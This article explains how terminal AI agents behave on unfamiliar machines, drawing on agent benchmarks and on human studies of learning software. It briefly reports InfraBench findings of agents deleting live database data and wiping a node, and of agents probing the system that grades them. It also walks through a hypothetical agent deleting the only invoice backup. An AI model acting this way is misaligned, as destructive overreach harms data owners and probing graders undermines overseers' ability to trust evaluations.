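# AI agents in unfamiliar software environments: distribution shift and situational knowledge

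## Terminal agents, distribution shift and situational knowledge

A terminal agent is a language model that works on a task on a computer by typing commands, reading the output and choosing the next command. Examples include Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Programmers use these agents mainly to write and repair code, but they can also configure a server, restart a database or erase a disk. An agent often works on an unfamiliar machine, with a short instruction and little information about what the machine is for.

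Suppose a company connects such an agent to one of its servers and tells it, "The disk is nearly full, please free up some space." The agent has little more than a shell prompt, the line of text at which the machine accepts a command. An employee who got the same message would know that the server holds the billing database and that the finance department closes its books on Thursday. She would know that the big folder named `old_backup` is the only surviving copy of last year's invoices, because the proper backup machine broke in the spring and nobody has replaced it. She would also know that she may delete ordinary log files after thirty days but has to keep the access logs for the auditors. If she had forgotten any of this, she would know whom to ask. Hardly any of this information is in a file on the server, and the quickest way to free up space there is to delete `old_backup`.

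### Commands, containers and the agent's loop

A terminal is a channel for text going into and out of a computer. The shell is the program that reads this text as commands and runs them. A command is usually the name of a program followed by a few options. For example, `ls` lists the files in a folder and `rm` deletes them. GNU's *What is a shell?*, part of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, describes a shell as a programming language too. Users can save a series of commands in a file, which then works as a command with the same status as those that came with the system. Two servers with the same operating system may therefore offer different commands, or the same command may do different things on each.

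Every command returns an exit code, a number that shows how it ended. Under the convention in GNU's *Exit Status*, zero means success and any other number means some kind of failure, such as 127 when the shell can't find the command. The code shows only whether the program did what the user typed, so an `rm` that deletes the last copy of a company's invoices still returns zero.

Docker's *What is a container?* defines a container as an isolated process with all the files it needs. Containers on the same machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas a virtual machine includes a whole operating system with its own kernel. Containers are convenient for research because deleting one doesn't affect the others, and if an agent wrecks one, the next run can start from a fresh copy.

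A program called the scaffold (many writers call it a harness) passes text to the model and carries out its commands. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the cycle. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of the tools it can use and the user's task. The model replies with either a request to run a command or a final message to the user. If the reply is a request, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. The cycle ends when the model replies with a final message. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram in a project's README file. The model first requests `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the scaffold adds the contents to the text before the model replies again. Researchers call the full record of a run its trajectory, and one piece of reasoning with one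 action a step.

According to Bolin, Codex starts by giving the model a message about permissions, which covers the folders the agent may write to, the rules on network access and when it should ask the user first. Developers and users can add their own instructions. Codex then describes the local environment, giving only the current folder and the name of the user's shell. The agent begins without the employee's knowledge unless someone has written it into the optional instructions.

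A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed as it works. They change only if someone fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Anything it finds out about a server during a run is available to it only as text in its context, the material it can read at that moment. Context is limited, so when a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may leave out details from earlier commands.

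A command's effects on a computer can last after the command has finished. The PyPI page for *mini-swe-agent* describes a deliberately minimal agent with a core of about a hundred lines of code and Bash as its only tool. It runs each command in a fresh process, so changing folders in one command doesn't affect where the next one starts, but a deleted file stays deleted. The survey *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this persistent state as basic to terminal agents: commands alter the environment, and what the agent then sees has to shape what it does next. The survey's definition excludes a chatbot that writes one command for a person to paste.

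Persistence lets an agent build on its own work, but Bin and colleagues note that it also carries errors forward. Suppose an agent upgrades a shared library at step 4 because it assumes that nothing else needs the old version. At step 9 a different service crashes. The agent assumes the crash is part of the fault it came to fix and starts repairing the service. Its observations from then on are accurate, but they describe a machine that the agent itself broke. Someone who reads the trajectory afterwards may identify step 4 as the decisive error, the step that determined that the run would fail, although nothing looked wrong until step 9.

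Other mistakes cannot be repaired. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that fix computing infrastructure, includes a review of action logs from 515 trials. The reviewers found agents deleting live data on a replica of Cassandra, a database that keeps copies on several machines, and wiping a whole node to make it rejoin the others after a network fault. They flagged three destructive file operations in all. They recorded only what they flagged, so three is a minimum and cannot be used to calculate a rate. A test that checks only whether the database is running again would miss the data loss.

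### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers train or test a system and those in which people use it. A system that works well on one kind of machine may not work well on another.

Terminal agents' good records come from benchmarks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) calls Terminal-Bench the standard benchmark for these agents and reports that it has 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a container to work in, tests that check the result and a reference solution. An agent's pass rate is the share of attempts whose final state passes the tests. The billing server has no tests or reference solution, other people use it while the agent works, and there is no fresh copy for the next attempt. Its files also differ from those in a benchmark container, where most are relevant to the task because somebody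 built the container for it, and where losing a file harms nobody. Nearly everything on the server is there for reasons unrelated to disk space, and losing a file could harm the finance department.

*TerminalWorld* (2026) also argues that the tasks in existing benchmarks often differ from what developers do at a terminal, so a high score may be a poor guide to performance on routine work. *TerminalWorld* introduces a new benchmark, and papers that do so usually criticize earlier ones. Still, comparing a task container with a working server reveals most of the differences.

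Distribution shift and a lack of knowledge about the machine are separate problems, though they often occur together and are easy to confuse. The billing server may be an ordinary Linux machine, of a type that appears thousands of times in the training data, and the agent will still not know what `old_backup` contains. Conversely, an agent might do well on a very odd machine whose owner had left good notes.

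### Four questions about a machine

Situational knowledge is knowledge of this particular environment, meaning the machine with its files, programs, permissions, services and connections, and the people around it. Most of it answers one of four questions:

- What is here?
- What state is it in?
- What is it for, and who depends on it?
- What may I do?

An agent can fairly easily find out what is on a machine by running commands that list files, programs and versions. Commands also show the machine's state, such as how full the disk is, which services are down, and whether an upgrade stopped halfway. Information about the state goes out of date, because other people and programs keep working and each of the agent's own actions changes it.

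Purpose is much harder to determine by inspecting a machine. A server holds some clues, such as its name, a comment in a settings file or a list of the computers that connect to it. But `old_backup` is precious because a different machine broke and nobody bought a replacement. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organisations and then surveyed 80 more. Participants reported that much of the knowledge their projects depended on, such as the reasons for a design or an old constraint that still applied, had never been written down. Better file search does not help with that. One participant would ask the developer why the code looks as it does, "but the model has no way to ask". These are the builders' own accounts, mostly from large technology companies, and they concern code more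 than servers, though servers are probably no better documented.

File permissions determine what the operating system lets an agent do, but not whether the agent has authority to do it. An administrator's account allows nearly anything, including deleting logs that the auditors want. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that nobody can judge an agent's authority for an action from the action's content alone. The judgment also depends on who gave the command, whether the overall task is approved, whether the action serves that task, and whether information stays where it belongs. These checks have to be repeated at every step, because an early violation can compromise later actions that seem acceptable by themselves. In the disk example, `rm -r old_backup` might be routine cleanup on one server but delete needed data on another.

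Background knowledge is the general knowledge that an agent or a person brings to any new machine, such as the fact that `df` shows free disk space, that Linux logs usually live under `/var/log`, and that folders with "old" in their names are usually safe to remove. An agent that lacks situational knowledge can fall back on assumptions like the last one, which are tempting because they are usually right. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on how organisations might package what they know for agents, describes an agent's plans as hypotheses that come from trained rules of thumb, while their execution depends on the organisation the agent is in. If the agent doesn't check a hypothesis and it turns out to be wrong, the agent acts on a false premise.

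Situational knowledge differs from "situational awareness", which in AI safety research usually refers to a model's knowledge that it is a model or that somebody is testing it. An agent could correctly infer that its task comes from a benchmark and still not know which of two databases is live. The review in *InfraBench* also flagged 22 actions in which agents probed the system grading them. This hints that they had some sense of being tested, although an agent that stumbled on a badly hidden grader would leave similar traces. Either way, the agents would not have learned from this whether a Cassandra replica was safe to delete.

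### Two claims about why agents fail

One common explanation is that agents fail in unfamiliar environments because they act without the context people have. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) says that real work "requires procedural knowledge and organizational context". It introduced "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them, and likens writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* compares today's agents, which it describes as brilliant but "often missing important context", to a mathematical genius who does your taxes from first principles, when most people would rather have an experienced tax adviser.

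Anthropic was presenting a feature meant to fill this gap, so its account should be discounted somewhat. But *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well such skills work, starts from much the same premise, that models have broad capabilities but lack the procedural knowledge that particular lines of work require. The tax comparison also blurs a distinction that matters a great deal for terminal agents. An experienced adviser has background knowledge of tax law, which carries over from client to client, and also knows this client's affairs, which do not. An agent could have all the background knowledge and still delete the invoices.

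The rival claim is that agents lack something other than knowledge, perhaps the habit of looking before they act or the ability to change their plans based on what they see. Language models have absorbed manuals and forum answers for more programs than any administrator will ever use, so on this view a shortage of commands is unlikely to be the problem, and a shortage of facts about the machine is only part of it.

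Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, offer the most direct evidence for it. They accept that an agent starts each task without knowledge of the code it will work on, but they placed a complete solution to the task in the environment, which is more help than any onboarding guide would give. On Terminal-Bench, the agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. A lack of knowledge cannot explain that gap, since the information was already in their context. However, the three models tested were well short of the strongest available in late 2026, and an agent might leave a file alone because it looks like an answer key.

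The claims lead to different predictions. If missing context is the main problem, an agent with the employee's notes should do about as well as the employee. If the rival claim is right, many agents will read the notes and carry on as before. For example, a text file inside `old_backup` might state that this is the only copy. An agent that deletes the folder without opening it failed to look for a fact it could have found. An agent that reads the file and deletes the folder anyway has a worse problem, which more documentation will not fix. But if the agent reads the file and leaves the folder alone, it only needed the missing fact to act correctly.

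The missing-context claim is harder to defend when the agent is compared with a new employee on her first morning. She doesn't know what `old_backup` contains either, but she is aware of this, so she would probably ask someone who knows instead of deleting it. Defenders of the claim can reply that she has someone to ask. Codex can ask its user, but the user who typed one sentence about a full disk may not know about the invoices either.

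## How people find their way in software they do not know

How people behave in unfamiliar software determines whether a new employee's awareness of her own ignorance would protect the invoices. Researchers have studied this behavior since the early 1980s, using diaries, interviews, laboratory tasks and, in one case, a video game. Their subjects were mostly office workers, students and programmers, so the results apply only loosely to someone with an administrator's account on a live server.

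### Learning at work

For *A Field Study of Exploratory Learning Strategies* (1996), Rieman followed 14 people, from secretaries to computer scientists, through a week of ordinary work. Each kept a daily log of all their work and filled in a slip whenever they learned something new about a computer or another office machine, or tried to and failed. Rieman went through the log with them at the end of each day and interviewed them after the week ended. The log had no category for learning, so that people would be less likely to explore more than usual just because it interested the investigator.

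The 14 people logged about 243 hours at their computers and 60 learning events. Trial and error appears on 37 of the slips, reading a paper manual on 26 and asking someone on 16 (a slip could list several methods). On-line help appears on nine, never as the only method. Trial and error was the only method on nine slips and was combined with a manual on 17. Three people later explained that they often used trial and error to work out what a manual meant.

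In the interviews, nine people said they first tried things out when stuck, three said they went to the manual and two said they asked for help. Manuals and colleagues were more common as a second step. Rieman also cites a 1984 survey of 121 users of a word-processing program, in which the same three sources came out on top but in a different order. In that survey, 47% put the manual first, 21% experimenting and 18% help from other users.

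People explored software almost entirely to get real tasks done. No one logged any time exploring a program without a task in mind. One linguist spent over five hours inventing small tasks to try on newly acquired software, and he admitted that his work didn't justify the time. Thirteen of the 14 participants said they explored little or not at all beyond what a current or upcoming task required, and seven said this was because they lacked time or gained too little from it. A doctoral student in computer science said he would look for a feature, give up if he couldn't find it quickly, and try again when the same problem came up on another day.

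People tend not to explore a system further than their task requires. An employee clearing a full disk will find out which folder is filling it, but she may never learn why that folder exists. Her advantage over the agent builds up slowly, as she deals with one problem after another on the same machines for months and remembers the answers.

In experiments by Engelbeck and later Franzke, which Rieman reviews, people faced with unfamiliar menus and controls tended to pick the one whose label resembled the words of their task. This strategy quickly uncovers a program's basic functions, but a misleading label can stop people altogether. Someone told to free up space who finds a folder named `old_backup` is in much the same position, except that the label seems to fit the task perfectly.

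The less experienced users took whatever help was available, while the experienced ones first judged how unfamiliar the software was and chose a method accordingly. The doctoral student needed the tutorial and examples for programs that came "out of the blue", but he just started working in those that resembled something he knew, such as another text editor. A researcher in industry gave simple programs a quick try, but for a large one he began with the manual, then looked through the menus before starting real work. He had reason to be careful, since he had once learned an inefficient way to use a Microsoft Word feature by trial and error.

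The 14 volunteers reported their own behaviour, and each slip recorded only what its writer noticed. They were also well educated and mostly had manuals and support staff within reach. Rieman warns that people working at home or in very small offices may behave differently. An administrator working alone at night is more like them than like a secretary in a university department.

### What UNIX experts know

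In 1984, Draper studied users of UNIX, the operating system on which Linux is modelled, and observed that essentially nobody was an expert in all of it. Rieman reports Draper's finding that the more experienced users differed from the others in knowing how to experiment with the system, where to look for answers, and whom to ask when those methods failed.

Greenberg (1993), in *Using commands in UNIX*, re-examined Draper's work and another study from the same year, using long-term records of what people typed into a UNIX shell. Greenberg's analysis supported the earlier statistics, but some of the conclusions drawn from them were misleading. Greenberg warns that figures pooled over many users can hide important differences between individuals. For example, a command might look common because one group uses it often, even though another never does.

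Such counts also omit much of what people typed. Greenberg treats the first word of a line as the command, so `print -f 31 -t 40 galley.text` counts as `print`, and ignores lines that produced system errors. The counts therefore record a person's vocabulary but not how well they combined the words, which is where novices and experts differed most.

Doane, Pellegrino and Klatzky (1990), in *Expertise in a Computer Operating System*, examined how UNIX users of varying experience pictured the system, gave them commands to understand and to write, and followed some of them over time. Doane, Kintsch and Polson built a computer simulation of these users, and their *Action Planning* gives more detail on the command-writing tasks. The novices had used UNIX for eight months on average, the intermediates for two years and the experts for five.

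Some tasks needed a single command, such as listing the files in a folder. Others needed several unrelated commands, for example to list the files in a folder, sort the contents of one file and show the first ten lines of another. In a composite task, the commands depended on each other. For example, a person could show the first ten file names in alphabetical order with `ls | sort | head`. Each vertical bar, called a pipe, sends the output of one command into the next, so `sort` orders the names from `ls` and `head` keeps the first ten.

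Novices and intermediates could write the separate commands, but only the experts could successfully combine them into composites. Length can't explain the difference, because the composite tasks were no longer than the sets of unrelated commands. All of the participants had taken a course that taught pipes and set homework on them, yet most needed years of practice before they could write composites reliably.

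Doane and colleagues also found that novices had a fuller picture of the concrete levels of UNIX, including particular commands, while experts best represented the higher levels. A higher-level idea might be that most programs read a stream of text and produce another, from which a user can infer what should be possible with a program she has never run. Most of the people followed over time became more expert, learning simple commands and basic modules before complex commands and advanced utilities. Expertise could also decline, depending on how much a person used the system.

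Doane, McNamara and colleagues (1991) ran a follow-up experiment to find out what was missing, reported in *Action Planning*, a second paper with that main title. They gave 21 composite problems to 22 students with between six months and six years of UNIX experience. After each wrong answer, the student saw one more hint, in a fixed order from vague to explicit. An early hint gave only the kind of command needed, a later one named the symbol that sends output to a file, and the last gave the answer.

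The hints corresponded to four kinds of knowledge that the researchers thought a composite required:

- the names and options of the commands;
- the symbols that redirect input and output;
- the general fact that redirection is possible;
- which commands can pass their output on or take input from another (`sort` can take it, `ls` cannot).

Students knew most about the individual commands and least about which ones could be connected. Abstract hints helped the experts. The others improved when a hint named the actual command or symbol, but they did best only after learning what order the parts went in. Doane and colleagues attribute this to memory load, because the user has to keep track of what each command has produced and where it goes next. They report only the first four problems, and the overall difference in knowledge between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical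 significance, so the memory explanation is less secure than the finding about composites.

The scoring also accepted only the shortest possible command. A student who saved an intermediate result in a temporary file got no credit even if the final output was right, although that would usually be good enough at work. The experiments therefore measured skill at combining commands, which is narrower than the ability to get a job done on a UNIX machine.

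Together, the UNIX studies describe experts who may know only some of the commands but understand how commands combine, so they can build ones nobody has shown them. They also have ways of finding out what they don't know. Manuals cover commands and pipes, but whom to ask about a particular server depends on the organisation, so experts who change jobs have to learn that again.

### What colleagues contribute

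A colleague's help is most valuable to someone who doesn't realise there is anything to ask. Rieman describes an experiment in which people had to make a graph from a spreadsheet in an unfamiliar program. A few did not realise that the program could plot the data itself, so they ignored the menus for creating graphs and looked for drawing tools. The same kind of false assumption misleads agents. Rieman notes that brief help from another user may be critical in such cases.

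Murphy-Hill, Lee and colleagues, in *How Do Users Discover New Tools in Software Development and Beyond?* (2015), studied how often people get help like that. They interviewed 18 programmers with 3 to 32 years of experience, then recruited 76 software users, from programmers to librarians, to keep a diary of the tools they discovered during a week at work. They used "tool" to mean anything in software that helps with a task, even a single command in an editor.

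One interviewee was sharing a text editor with a colleague over a network when he saw text change in a way he couldn't explain. He asked what the colleague had done, and learned a two-key command that he later found very useful. He could hardly have searched for it, since he didn't know it existed.

When the interviewers asked for the best ways of discovering tools, most of the 18 programmers named two. Twelve chose watching a colleague and nine chose a colleague's recommendation, well ahead of any other answer. They said they trusted the other person's judgement and could see the tool working on a real problem. But when they recalled how they had found particular tools, colleagues accounted for only eight of 36 cases. In ten cases, they had come across the tool while exploring a program.

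Learning about tools from colleagues appeared even rarer in the diaries. Murphy-Hill et al. estimate from them that an average user learns of a tool through a colleague's recommendation about once every two months, and by watching a colleague about once every eight months. The diary keepers did not rate colleagues as an especially effective source either. Six weeks later, they were frequently using seven of the 13 tools they had come across themselves and none of the five that a colleague had recommended, though these numbers are very small. The interviewees may also have been unusually keen on sharing, since most had volunteered through an open-source conference.

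These figures all concern chance discoveries. People who already had a problem to solve turned to others more often. Of 87 diary reports about such problems, 40 involved written material, 22 a colleague's recommendation and 21 exploring the program. People estimated that getting the answer took about seven minutes on average from a colleague and twelve and a half from written material, though they may have taken different problems to each.

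The employee with the full disk will therefore get help from colleagues mainly if she asks. Someone might mention unprompted that `old_backup` is the only copy of last year's invoices, but that could take months. She has to suspect that the folder matters before she can ask about it.

### A video game with the clues removed

Rieman's and Doane's teams studied people who already knew a good deal about computers. Researchers can't remove such background knowledge from a person to measure how much it helps, but they can fairly easily change a game so that the knowledge no longer applies. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They told players only which arrow keys to use and to finish as fast as possible.

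In this research, a prior is a belief about the world that a person holds before getting any evidence from the situation at hand, and it serves as background knowledge. The researchers redrew the game so that particular priors no longer helped, but kept the layout and the shortest route to the goal the same. For each version they recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and nobody could play twice. They recorded how long each player took, how many times the player died and was sent back to the start, and how many different game states the player passed through, as a measure of how much searching was needed.

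| Version | What changed | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Unusual ladders | Ladders looked normal but needed an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| No meaning | Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| No visible surfaces | Empty space had textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
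| Reversed meaning | Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, the ladder like fire, the key and door like dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| No similarity | As with "no visible surfaces", but every platform and ladder also looked different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| No distinct objects | Coloured decoy blocks covered the platforms and hid the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No object priors at all | All information about objects, their meaning, surfaces and similarity hidden together | 20 | 40 | About 9 times the original |

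Players also needed about three minutes when the researchers turned the whole game on its side or reversed the arrow keys.

Losing very general beliefs slowed players the most. A player who can't tell a key from a spike can still head for whatever stands out and assume that things that look alike behave alike. Without those two habits, the game took more than four times as long as the original. Software has similar regularities, such as options that mean the same thing in many programs, and an administrator on an unfamiliar Linux server relies on them without thinking.

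Players mainly used the meaning of objects to plan. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, as the solution requires, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. Players took longer when the objects' appearance was misleading (6.1 minutes) than when it had no meaning (4.3 minutes). Similarly, a folder called `data7` would give the employee no help, but she might look inside, whereas the name `old_backup` would mislead her about how much the contents matter.

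The redrawn games were also more cluttered, which alone might slow people down. To check, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, which began with no knowledge of keys or ladders. It did about as well without meaning, distinct objects or visible surfaces as with them. Only the loss of similarity made it worse, roughly doubling the number of actions it needed. The researchers attributed this to the agent's type of neural network, which treats similar-looking patches of an image alike. The check is limited because the agent played a smaller game, as the full one was too hard for it, and because clutter that doesn't affect a program may still slow people down.

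With all the object priors hidden, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many participants said they could solve the game only by memorising it. If the 20-minute average covers only players who finished, it understates the difficulty.

Priors could also mislead. In a separate, very simple game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, reasonably assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

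The experiment shows that background knowledge makes exploration much easier and that the most general knowledge can matter most. We can't infer from it how much slower an administrator would be on an unusual server. The game showed everything on the screen, while most of what matters about a server is hidden. The players had no manual and nobody to ask, although these were two of the three main resources in Rieman's diaries. Most importantly, players could die without penalty. Even in the original version, the average player died three times before succeeding quickly, and nobody can learn about a live database by failing repeatedly.

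### How much familiarity is worth

The studies so far mix people who differ in skill. Measuring what knowledge of a particular system adds requires comparing skilled people who do the same work with and without that knowledge. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports a small comparison of this kind by researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They compared how long maintainers and contractors took to resolve issues, which are requests for a repair or a change, from one of METR's own code repositories. The maintainers looked after that code as part of their job, while the contractors were outside programmers who had not worked on it.

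On the four issues with times for both groups, the maintainers took 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes, and the contractors took 81, 113, 69 and 93. Kwa and colleagues summarise this by saying that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

Four pairs from one repository are a very small sample. Two of the contractors scored only 0.25 and 0.75 out of 1, so their times are for incomplete work, and one of the others had a slightly different version of the issue. The maintainers may also have thought about the problems before timing began, which would have given them an advantage. The true factor could be much smaller or larger, though it would be surprising if familiarity made no difference.

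Another comparison in the same paper suggests that people work more slowly in code they do not know. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real programs, includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors, who had not had those hours, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes each. The estimates are guesses, so some of the gap may come from optimism.

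Familiarity helped people judge work as well as do it. When METR had both groups grade proposed solutions, maintainers took about 3.5 minutes for each and contractors about 8. The maintainers' grades also agreed much more closely with one another, with correlations of 88–91% compared with 50–60% for the contractors. An outsider who finishes a job on an unfamiliar system, whether a new employee or an agent, is therefore poorly placed to tell whether it went well.

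Some of the contractors' questions showed gaps in background knowledge, such as "what is DVC?", about a tool for managing data, and "what is bootstrapping again?", about a statistical method. The language models that METR tried on the same issues consistently knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the wider context of the code. One issue called for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer completed it in five minutes, but the models failed it in all of roughly 30 runs.

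Those models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, are long out of date, so their failure is weak evidence of what current models can do with ten files. The maintainers' lead over the contractors came partly from general knowledge that a language model already has and partly from knowledge of this code, which it lacks, but four pairs of times are too few to show how large each part was. People learn a particular codebase slowly. Kwa and colleagues note that new hires begin to complete their onboarding, and to produce economic value, after around a month.

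### People break unfamiliar systems too

People, like agents, can do damage in software they do not know. Carroll and Mazur reported in 1986, in work that Rieman cites, that novices exploring a completely new system often made major errors from which they could not recover, even with basic manuals and tutorials. METR's contractors were not novices, but one of them still spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute job and earned a quarter of the marks.

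Asking for help also has drawbacks, and some people avoid it. Two of Rieman's informants would never post a question to an on-line discussion group because they found it humiliating, and another thought that frequent questions annoyed the experts. Interviewees told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that deadlines and physical isolation cut them off from what their coworkers knew. The employee with a nearly full disk is also short of time, and she may not want to spend her first morning interrupting strangers.

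People, like agents, sometimes delete the wrong folder. This is a good objection to the claim that human knowledge prevents such mistakes, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that experienced people take precautions that make their mistakes less harmful. Rieman gives the example of saving a large file before trying a command that will change all of it. Many informants also separated the problems they would try to solve from those they would hand straight to support staff, and almost always handed over faulty hardware. A person can do both without knowing the system, as long as she recognises that she doesn't know it.

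The evidence for this narrower claim is indirect. Rieman's informants recorded what they learned but not what they broke, and Carroll and Mazur's subjects were beginners on the office computers of the 1980s. Neither study measured how often experienced administrators destroy data on unfamiliar machines, so there is no human rate to compare with an agent's. An employee alone with a full disk on a Sunday night might well decide to delete `old_backup`. If she is in the habit of making her changes reversible, she will copy it to another machine first, so that deleting it frees just as much space without losing the invoices.

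## What a model knows about a machine before its first command

A model starts work on the billing server with far more background knowledge than the employee has, all of it stored in its weights. Anything else it knows before its first command comes from what the scaffold has put in its context.

### What the scaffold supplies

Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* lists the basic facts that Claude Code gives the model about the machine: the working directory (the folder where the agent starts), the platform, the shell and the operating system version. Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's software kit may supply less. The kit's minimal default prompt covers how to call tools but, according to Anthropic, omits context about the working directory and environment. The same model can therefore start on the same server with different information, depending on the scaffold.

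Codex gives the model only the folder and the shell, and its default prompt adds instructions but no facts about the machine. *PEEK* (2026), a paper on agents that work with long contexts, reprints the prompt's opening, which tells the model to be "precise, safe, and helpful" and that it may receive context from the harness, "such as files in the workspace". This text ships with Codex, so it does not vary from machine to machine.

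A few facts about a machine can rule out many mistakes. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code runs on macOS, Windows and three kinds of Linux, and works with four shells. A command written for one of these may fail on another. The model can use the platform and shell to choose the right family of commands, but it can't work out from them which programs are installed, how full the disk is or what `old_backup` contains. On the billing server, the opening context might be a folder path, the words "Linux" and "bash", a version number and one sentence about a full disk. The model has to fill in the rest from what it learned in training or by inspecting the machine.

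### Programs that change

A model's training data covers many releases of the same program, while a machine usually has only one of them. Most measurements of this mismatch concern Python libraries, which are collections of functions that other programs can call. Libraries change much as shell commands do, with new releases adding functions, renaming arguments and dropping old features.

An early test, *GitChameleon* (2024), had 116 programming problems, each for a stated version of a library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to 328 problems on 26 libraries and ran every answer against the stated version. One problem asked for a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini used the argument `bw`, but that version required `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead.

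The leading models solved 48–51% of the problems at the first attempt. The library versions dated from 2014 to 2023, within the period that most of the models' training covered. So the training text probably contained the right answers, mixed with answers for other versions.

Those scores are out of date, but the experiments on what improved them are still informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 48.8% to 65.9% when it was given the error from a simple test and a chance to try again. Documentation raised GPT-4.1 from 48.5% to 58.5%. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with internet and terminal access, scored 48.8%, the same as the model alone. An agent with a terminal can check its answer, but it is likely to do so only if it treats the answer as uncertain. Claude Code may also have lacked the right library versions to test against.

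Newer models still do worse on functions that have changed. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) has about 125,000 test items covering 29 releases of three scientific Python libraries. It compares stable functions, which were the same in every release, with evolving ones, which were added, changed or removed in at least one release. The scores below are averages out of 100 over several tasks, such as filling in a missing function call and recalling a function's arguments.

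| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The gap was widest for the most recent releases. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall, but their scores fell in the same way from older releases to newer ones. The main tests allowed no extended reasoning. When Cipollone and colleagues repeated one part on three models with reasoning enabled, scores rose but the gap remained.

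Telling the models which version to write for made no measurable difference. When they had to fill in a missing call, a description of the function with its name removed raised accuracy by 10–20 points, but adding the version number raised it no further. This result is a little weaker than it looks, because stable functions outnumbered evolving ones by about five to one in that task, and a version number can't help with a function that never changed. Still, it suggests that an agent gains little from running `--version` unless it then opens the documentation for that version.

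The models also had no obvious reason to look anything up. When they chose the wrong function, it often did exist in the stated version. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent consults documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and code that runs without an error reveals no gap. This is plausible, but they tested models without tools, so they did not show that agents behave this way.

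Outdated calls that still run may account for only a small share of failures. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested models on problems that could be solved with either a current function or an outdated one that still worked. The best of the models adapted for this work scored 26.83% when only current functions counted as correct, and accepting outdated ones would have added 4.88 points.

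### Programs the model has never seen

A function added or changed after training is a harder case, because the model has learned either nothing about it or only the older version. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such changes to popular Python libraries and asked 11 models to write a short example of each. When the models were given only a brief note on the change, 74.64% of the examples used the new or changed function, and 42.55% of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%.

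Some of the failed examples used the old function even though the note described the new one, so text in the context does not always override what a model learned in training. Also telling the models to check the code against the documentation helped, especially with new and modified functions. The 11 models included GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama, which are several generations old, and current models probably follow documentation better.

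In-house programs are harder still, since public text may not mention them. Direct measurements of how models handle them are hard to find. The nearest substitute is the 97 entirely new functions in Ashik and colleagues' collection, but these belong to well-known libraries whose conventions the models had already learned, while a program that one employee wrote for one company may follow no convention.

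Suppose the billing server has a program called `billctl`, and the agent wants to see which old records the program would remove. The agent types `billctl purge --dry-run`, because many programs have a `--dry-run` option that shows what a command would do without doing it. If `billctl` has no such option, a well-written version will stop with an error, but a poorly written one will ignore the unknown option and delete the records. The agent could have run `billctl --help` first, which in most programs prints the real options and changes nothing.

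### The same command on Linux and macOS

Programs with the same name can take different options on different machines. Most Linux systems use the GNU versions of the basic commands, while macOS uses versions descended from BSD, a branch of the UNIX family. A well-known example is `sed`, which edits text according to short instructions.

Suppose a service uses port 8080, and the agent has to change this to 9090 in a settings file called `app.conf`. On most Linux machines, this command works:

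`sed -i 's/8080/9090/' app.conf`

The command `sed -i 's/8080/9090/' app.conf` is meant to replace 8080 with 9090 in `app.conf`. The `-i` option makes `sed` change the file itself instead of printing the edited text. With GNU `sed`, a suffix for a backup copy is optional and must be joined directly to `-i`. The macOS version always requires a suffix, so it treats `s/8080/9090/` as the suffix and `app.conf` as the editing instructions. It then stops with an error and leaves the file unchanged.

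| Command | GNU `sed` | macOS `sed` |
|---|---|---|
| `sed -i 's/8080/9090/' app.conf` | Edits the file | Gives an error |
| `sed -i '' 's/8080/9090/' app.conf` | Gives an error | Edits the file |
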